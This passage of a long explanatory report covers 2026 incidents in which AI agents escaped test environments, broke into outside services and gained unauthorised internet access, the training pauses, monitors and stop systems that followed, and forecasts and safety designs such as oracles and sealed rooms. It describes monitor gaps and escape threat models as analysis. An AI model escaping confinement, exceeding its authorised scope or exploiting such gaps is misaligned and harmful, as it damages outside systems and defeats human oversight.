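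| Summer | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks; most then resumed |
| September | OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| October | OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without the live internet | No end date |
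| November | Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model | Until January at the earliest |

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after the first halt, the company fairly quickly restored a more limited way for models to run code, then examined each type of work before letting it restart. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and customer-facing work continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

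The work that resumed was more constrained than before. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model. Software also monitors all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

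Some of this followed from an existing rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI judged that its upcoming model Astra might be at that level in cybersecurity, and it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Greater capability led to closer supervision in this case, whereas users of coding agents tend to supervise less as they come to trust the model.

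The second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. During the pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms that training restarted on 1 October.

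### Training without the internet

OpenAI's agents still train with general-purpose tools, including browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. But they now use these tools on a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet, and may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

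Before the change, people who knew the work had warned that isolation would be burdensome. In September, an OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom pointed out that thousands of researchers build and alter the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that disconnecting data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and doubted that this was worthwhile for a company acting alone. OpenAI found a less burdensome version, in which a model can practise browsing on stored pages while its researchers stay online. That makes the limit easier to keep, because OpenAI would gain less by removing it.

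The barrier is incomplete because, after July, OpenAI kept connections to some services for purposes such as logging and checking identities. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company set its own agents to look for weaknesses, they found some limited internet access through almost all of these services. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws and tightened the network. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it adds that the agents found no route they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

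Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a weakness that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI has also made it faster to stop an agent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's limits from training to release. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a system called Control Room can now end a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Deciding to give that order may take much longer, because the targets OpenAI published in August allow up to 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for staff to investigate. An agent that acted every five seconds would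 take 720 actions in that hour.

The limits also loosen again after training. IT之家 reports that when OpenAI's staff start using a new model, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring. A model can therefore go from a closed copy of the web to a real company's systems before any customer has used it.

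### Anthropic's halts and delays

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during several security tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company confirmed at the end of August that testing would restart, with new rules for outside testers, and moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) also lists real-time monitoring and stricter controls on training.

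A company can only tighten a limit in response to a failure it has noticed. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the problem. If so, some of the freedom agents had in early 2026 came from poor supervision rather than a deliberate decision.

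Anthropic's chief executive announced the later delay, which was not a response to an incident, in an essay published on 30 November. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the stated reasons, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

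Anthropic has also restricted how it uses its own models. For 14 days after training a new one, it will not use that model for research into making the next one more capable, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports. Safety and security work is exempt, but Anthropic decides which work qualifies, so an outsider would find the rule hard to check.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about the six-week delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The blog also points out that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month" and released new models on 9 November. It says the delay is probably real, though, because making a false statement in a share prospectus is legally risky. But delaying the next model's training puts no new limit on the agents customers already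 use.

### One model, different limits

A developer can set different limits on the same model for different users. OpenAI did this when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, but Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax some of these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

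Suppose a hospital's security team and a criminal both ask for help finding weaknesses in the hospital's network. Their requests may be identical, so the words alone don't show which one the model should help. If OpenAI has verified the identities of the hospital's staff, it can lift the limit on their accounts only.

In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues against both unrestricted release and access for only a few chosen organisations. One reason it gives is that criminals can already do real harm with weaker models, while many defenders run old and badly maintained systems. On this view, tightly restricting the best model does less to stop attackers than one might expect, and it leaves most defenders without help.

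But selective release protects against bad users, and the incidents of 2026 happened without any. In both the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's tests, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards because the companies were testing them. These were the least restricted versions, and they attacked outsiders even though trusted people were running them. Trusted access therefore needs limits on the model's environment as well as checks on the user.

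Sometimes a developer holds back a whole model until it has better safeguards. Tech Trenches cites Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and probably lost much of a lead of several months. The delay was longer than any of the training pauses. It also counts against the claim that competition always overrides caution, although Anthropic was able to wait partly because it had a lead.

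### What the law requires of a company that uses agents

In 2023, constraints on AI agents usually took the form of voluntary advice. OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) recommended restricting what agents could do, requiring approval for consequential actions, monitoring agents automatically and ensuring that somebody could always switch them off. Lawmakers have since made some limits compulsory, but few of these laws apply to a business that simply buys an agent.

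| Rule | What it requires of an organisation using AI | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Give trained people the authority to oversee high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Nothing; it regulates developers | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing; it regulates developers | From January 2027 |
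| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | Health insurers must leave decisions on medical necessity to a licensed clinician | Since January 2025 |
| US market access rule for brokers | Block orders that exceed preset financial limits | Since 2011 |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty of human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company could probably comply by having trained staff watch an agent and intervene when necessary, because the law does not require them to approve every action. The staff must be aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The testers who approved most of the dangerous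 commands in Anthropic's experiment may well have shown this bias.

The duty covers uses such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's credit, so an agent that handles refunds or writes code would usually fall outside it. It also isn't in force yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first date is 16 months later than planned. The postponement took effect on 27 July, the same month as the Hugging Face attack, while developers were adding limits.

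OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The law and the code both cover how developers manage serious risks. A shop that gives an AI agent access to its customer database takes on no duties under either, though ordinary privacy, contract and negligence laws still apply.

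Rules for particular sectors are narrower but stricter. California's health law lets insurers use AI to prepare a case, but software cannot refuse treatment on grounds of medical necessity. This keeps human approval where an insurer would gain most by dropping it. The rule for brokers instead lets programs trade without human approval but requires automatic caps.

Insurers can also make unsupervised agents more expensive. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The clauses don't require anyone to supervise an agent, but a business whose insurer adopts them must pay for more of an agent's mistakes itself, which gives it more reason to check the agent's work. A start-up called AIUC instead sells insurance for agents that have passed an audit against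 its own standard. The market is too young to show whether either approach changes how companies behave.

### Should rules depend on autonomy?

Whether the laws above apply depends on how an organisation uses AI or who developed it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. Some existing rules treat the computing power used in training as a sign of danger, which he argues is inadequate for agents that gain much of their ability from computation at the time of use. A regulator could also count the actions in an agent's records more easily than it could measure everything those actions changed.

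The number of actions an AI agent takes without approval is a weak measure of how much harm it can do. A limit of ten would stop a coding agent from running a hundred commands in a disposable folder, but would allow a refund agent to make ten wrong payments of £2,000. Companies could also meet the limit by having somebody click "approve" after every tenth action without reading anything. Autonomy would work better as one part of a test that also considered what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions.

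In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent AI from building its own successor without people. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next ones, except for safety work. This would restrict how the developer may use the model without limiting its capability. UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Those limits would restrict capability itself, so a regulator would first have to find a way to measure it.

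### A lasting turn or a short interruption?

The pauses look temporary. One of OpenAI's lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and each ended once the company had strengthened its security. According to Diario TI, Anthropic describes its new measures as experiments and has not committed to them permanently. Progress has hardly slowed. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even with six weeks of no progress, a year at that pace would bring nearly 1.8 times the previous year's gain.

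The restrictions that followed have a better chance of lasting. OpenAI has made the stored web, the monitoring and the stop system part of its normal work, and it restarts or continues training only after testing these defences. It says it will keep the internet ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that OpenAI hasn't said what those would be. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as it later found, and it expects its monitoring to become harder to improve as models advance. If so, the case for these limits will grow stronger with each new model.

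OpenAI has also accepted limited outside scrutiny, signing agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. A company would find it harder to drop a safeguard quietly while assessors are on site.

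There is little sign that limits have tightened for customers. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code users about two weeks after it disclosed its incidents. OpenAI announced a wallet for shopping agents in November, while its own models in training could not visit a live website. These decisions can be consistent, since the models in training are newer and less well tested, and an approved card payment does limited harm. But the events of 2026 are much better evidence of tighter limits on developing new models than on using released ones. California forced Waymo off its freeways, but no regulator forced OpenAI or Anthropic to act, so either company could lift most of its new restrictions whenever it chose.

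## What do forecasts say about the pace?

Forecasters have written much more about when AI systems will be able to do long jobs alone than about when people will let them. Fewer forecasts cover the spread of AI through the economy than cover capability, and no large survey of forecasters appears to cover how often agents will act without approval. Even the capability forecasts range from 2027 to about 2050 for systems that could replace AI researchers or most office workers. Much of that range comes from different definitions, and much of the rest from a dispute about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

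### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest forecast takes METR's time horizon at 50 per cent success and assumes that it will keep doubling at a steady rate. If the horizon is h hours now and doubles every T months, the number of months until it reaches H hours is

T × log₂(H/h)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. To reach a working month, about 167 hours, the horizon has to double 3.8 times (log₂(167/12)). If it doubles every four months, it gets there in about 15 months, in May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it gets there in nearly 27 months, in April 2028.

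*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* points out that in METR's data the doubling time since 2024 has been closer to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put recent growth at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update still found exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check, but the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

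The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working month anywhere between July 2026 and October 2027. When METR revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The projection has held up reasonably well so far. It implies a horizon of 29 hours by November 2026 at the slower rate and 57 hours at the faster one. Faisal relays a report that recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, which is between the two.

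As METR (2026) warns, a horizon of one month would not mean that an agent could run unattended for a month.

### What the sum leaves out

An owner who wants an agent to succeed four times in five, rather than half the time, will have to wait longer. In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80 per cent success were roughly five times shorter than those at 50 per cent. Making up that difference takes about 2.3 doublings (log₂5), which is nine months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that the 80 per cent chart has the same exponential shape, so requiring 80 per cent reliability delays the date without changing the trend. Whether the same is true at 99 per cent remains an open question.

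The table repeats the sum from three starting points. The last uses Naam's estimate for real tasks inside OpenAI.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, METR's tasks, February 2026 | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, METR's tasks, spring 2026 | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 16 minutes at 80%, OpenAI's own tasks, October 2026 | 9.3 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |

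The last row uses doubling times from METR's tidier tasks, so it may be too optimistic. Naam concedes that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, which is about seven doublings. But he argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. Four months of data from one company are too little to show whether he is right. The row could also be too pessimistic, since OpenAI's researchers probably work faster than the people METR times.

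None of the rows accounts for missing information. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* limits its projection to "low-context" software work, which a capable programmer could do without knowing the company. Nobody has tracked whether missing facts and unclear goals hurt performance less as time horizons grow, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

The sum is probably too cautious for some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The port of Bun in 11 days was such a task. At 90 per cent success, it predicted a horizon of only hours or days for the same tasks. The same model could therefore have a horizon of ten years or one day, depending on how often its owner can accept failure.

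### Dates for replacing researchers and office workers

Some forecasters predict when AI will do whole jobs, including the AI Futures Project, which uses two milestones from AI research. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Both definitions describe a staffing decision, so they are closer than test scores to measuring what AI is permitted to do. But a company could replace its researchers and still have a manager approve every large experiment.

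AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought it would need from three years to one. If that horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after two.

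The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" who did well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions with looser definitions. Its "weakly general AI" question depends on a few tests, including a Turing test and an old video game. Its "first general AI system" question adds harder tests, such as assembling a model car.

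| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
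| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 | That it happens before 2100 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | That it happens before 2100 |

The forecasts in the first and last rows can both be right. A system could run AI research in 2027 and still do worse than a good lawyer or purchasing manager at their jobs, which give it far less automatic feedback to learn from. The panel's answers imply such a gap. The median superforecaster expects a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028 but puts AGI 19 years later. For the software milestone, experts gave 2030 and the public 2037.

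The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is only about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50 per cent only after 2050. The experts are also very unsure of the date. On the same assumption, their median estimates are a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

OpenAI's date is a target, and a company can announce a target it doesn't think it is likely to meet. In September, OpenAI judged by its own measurements that it had reached the previous step, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, gives no single date and treats slower, steady and much faster progress up to 2030 as plausible.

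### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The forecasts of 2027 rest largely on a study of one company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the speed-up five months ahead of the one in their scenario *AI 2027*.

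The argument for an early date based on this speed-up is that AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares a steady doubling time of four months with one that begins at four months and shrinks by 10 per cent with each doubling, again starting from 12 hours in February 2026.

| Time horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
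|---|---|---|
| One working month | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| One working year | July 2028 | November 2027 |
| A hundred working years | October 2030 | September 2028 |

In the last column, any number of doublings takes at most 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in June 2029. Real progress would meet some limit first, such as a shortage of computing power. The two curves reach a horizon of one working month only two months apart, but they reach a horizon of a century two years apart, so measurements taken so far can hardly show which curve is right. Forecasters who expect doubling times to shrink can therefore agree with the others about 2026 but disagree completely about 2029.

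Few people can check METR's evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Infobae says the estimate may also be too high because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the visit.

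The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. He adds that much of the improvement in Anthropic's public models came from the company catching up with its rivals.

OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the company's models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of a general capability index after August 2025. Epoch AI estimated a gain of 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate is only about 17 per cent higher. The indexes and periods differ, but a general doubling of the pace should have shown up more clearly.

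In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months to keep access to AI agents. If 60 per cent of a team with agents is worth a full team without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. Overall progress speeds up by less, because research also depends on experiments that need computing power. Most of the researchers also credited people rather than agents with the key ideas behind the latest models.

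Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, which seems a better reading of this evidence than treating it as likely. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months. The magazine calls this an outlier even among people who fear such disasters, most of whom still expect extreme risks to be a few years away.

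### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI capability more often than overestimated it, at least on work that a computer can check. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest 80 per cent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best measured model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report on another survey in the series, judges from recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

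Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had produced a machine-checked proof of one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. If mathematicians accept the proof, the event came 14 years before the 2040 deadline. Software can check such a proof line by line, though, so this success is weak evidence of how soon agents will handle work that depends on judgement.

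If METR's estimate is roughly right, specialists made the same mistake about the acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial effect.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, erred in the other direction. It has AI take over its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised that figure to about 75 per cent in July. At 65 per cent, AI would take over its own development between late 2027 and mid-2029. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than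 a hundred times those on real research work. Lifland and colleagues now claim that progress is ahead of the scenario on AI's contribution to research, which is a different quantity and so can be ahead while these measures are behind.

Kokotajlo's forecast has also moved by a year or more in three months. In August he gave a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by 10 November he and his co-authors all thought 2027 likely. The change came largely from one heavily redacted report, so it could easily reverse. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, an author attributes much of the gap between his own forecast and Kokotajlo's to intuition about how coding agents will progress, which can be hard to see in a model with many equations.

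### When will people grant permission?

The closest thing to a tested forecast of what AI systems will be allowed to do is about driverless cars. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster expects them to have 2.2 per cent of ride-hailing in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030, roughly doubling every year. The expert median for 2027 was higher, at 7.3 per cent. He warns that an accident and a regulatory backlash could stop growth for a year, which would cut his 2030 figure to about 9 per cent. California's freeway ban in November was a setback of this kind, although Waymo's cars kept running on ordinary streets. The forecast also depends on how many cars companies build and how many passengers want them, so it doesn't measure only what regulators allow.

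Stein's study of public tools projects how the range of actions open to software agents will change. His fitted curve for general-purpose tools levels off at 55 per cent of downloads, with an interval from 50 to 100 per cent. Their share was already 50 per cent, so the data are compatible both with no further growth and with general-purpose tools replacing all others.

The interval is so wide because the ceiling lies outside the observed data. A straight line from the first share (41 per cent) to the last (50 per cent, 15 months later) rises 0.6 points a month and would reach 57 per cent after another year, barely above the fitted ceiling. The line would be clearly above the ceiling only after two years, at 64 per cent. Stein's curve explains 84 per cent of the variation in the monthly shares, but that good fit to past data doesn't establish where the ceiling is. Even a firm ceiling would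 apply only to which tools developers download, not to whether agents have to ask before using them.

Forecasts of AI's spread through the economy address the question even less directly. The institute's experts expected generative AI to assist with 4 per cent of American working hours in 2025, 8 per cent in 2027 and 18 per cent in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. These figures fit the view that adoption takes years. But an hour in which somebody asks a chatbot for a synonym counts the same as an hour spent directing ten agents. An agent that worked all night with nobody present might add no working hours, so this measure could miss the least constrained agents.

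Estimating when constraints will loosen therefore means adding a delay to a forecast of capability. The delay has been short in coding, where Anthropic made auto mode the default in the same year that it was still asking users to approve each action. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 and took about five more years to sell rides on freeways. If agents can do month-long software jobs with 80 per cent success in early 2028, owners who can test the result might let them work unsupervised within the year. With a delay like Waymo's, equally capable agents that change live systems or move large sums would not work unsupervised until about 2033.

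## What does the pace imply for research priorities?

If agents can work unsupervised on code within two years but on live systems only from about 2033, a safety method that depends on tight limits could soon be useless for coding but keep working for years on live systems. Anyone choosing a research project therefore needs to know what each method assumes. Some designs are safe only if the AI system does nothing but answer questions. Others let it act, but only within one field. Methods that put the protection in outside software assume less about the model, but someone still has to foresee what the agent might do.

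### Systems that only answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study "oracles", AI systems that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the highest possible reward by escaping from its computer, and could write at least one thing that would eventually lead people to release it. If it could write anything, it would choose an answer that led to its release.

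Their low-bandwidth oracle can't do so, because it picks from a fixed list of answers that its owners believe to be safe. Suppose an investor asks which of 100 shares will do best next week. The list contains the 100 names and nothing else. The oracle picks one, the investor waits a week, and the oracle receives a reward of

R = (100 − r)/99

where r is the share's rank that week, so the best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The episode then ends. Each question has its own separate reward, so the oracle gains nothing by using one answer to prepare for a later one.

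Without this separation, answers that are safe one at a time could be dangerous together. Suppose the owners trust any 5-bit message, which can give one of 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but they have checked only the 32 messages, not the 1,024 pairs, and the oracles might produce a harmful pair. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow splitting a question this way only if the owners can check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the second.

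The investor's oracle also has a more ordinary weakness, because naming a share may push up its price. One proposal for such questions is a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. On a few randomly chosen occasions, a machine hides the answer, waits for the result and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, the oracle shuts down with no reward before people read its answer. Manipulating its readers therefore brings it no reward. However, its forecasts may be wrong when people do read them. In a simulation with 26 invented companies, publishing a forecast of 6 raises a company's profit from 6 to 7.8.

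Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, allow a longer exchange. They put the computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives rewards. When the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends. They argue that such a system has no reason to seek power outside the room:

1. It chooses actions only to increase its reward in the current episode.
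2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then it has already received all its reward for that episode.
4. Therefore influence over the outside world can't increase its reward.

They also prove that, given enough episodes, the system would earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over. But the system would have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives, and they describe it as "not remotely tractable". They contribute a way of arranging incentives, which they hope engineers can later build into practical systems.

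Open tools undermine both designs. A list of approved answers gives no protection if one of the options is to type any command, because nobody can check every command in advance. The argument for the sealed room fails at its second step, because an agent with a web browser can affect the world during an episode, and those effects may increase its reward, for example if it changes a page that the operator uses to check its work. Longer jobs make this worse, because an agent rewarded after a month of work has a month in which its outside influence could increase that reward.

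The designs still suit jobs that need only a choice from a list, such as picking which of 100 invoices an auditor should examine. The sealed room may also be more useful for training than for deployment. OpenAI's stored copy of the web applies the same idea with weaker isolation.

### Confining the effects to one field

An AI agent may still be safe if its effects stay within one field. Supporters of "bounded AI" want systems that are very good at designing drugs, say, but too weak at persuasion, hacking or general planning to cause a catastrophe. DeepMind's AlphaFold already fits this description. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which is valuable to biologists, and does nothing else. The builders of a bounded system would have to show how much harm it could do inside and outside its field, and whether people would notice in time to stop it. The less certain they are about the possible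 harm, the more reliable their means of stopping it has to be.

Limits on tools can cap the harm a model does, even when the model is general. If the refund agent can pay out at most £2,000 a day and has no other way to affect anything, a day's losses can't exceed £2,000, however badly the model behaves.

Limiting an AI system's effects works less well where the useful ability is also the dangerous one, as in finding weaknesses in computer networks. It also requires people to understand the field well enough to say which effects are acceptable, which rules out much open-ended research, including AI safety research. In early 2025, companies still needed a lot of engineering to fit a language model into each new job, which kept its effects narrow. Agents that operate whole computers and shared standards for tools have since removed much of that work. Limits now have to come mainly from permissions,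 which an operator can easily change.

Bounding one company's system also does not constrain its rivals' systems. Supporters of bounded AI hope that it would deliver enough of the benefits to make riskier, unbounded AI less attractive, but nobody has shown that it would.

### When a safety test goes out of date

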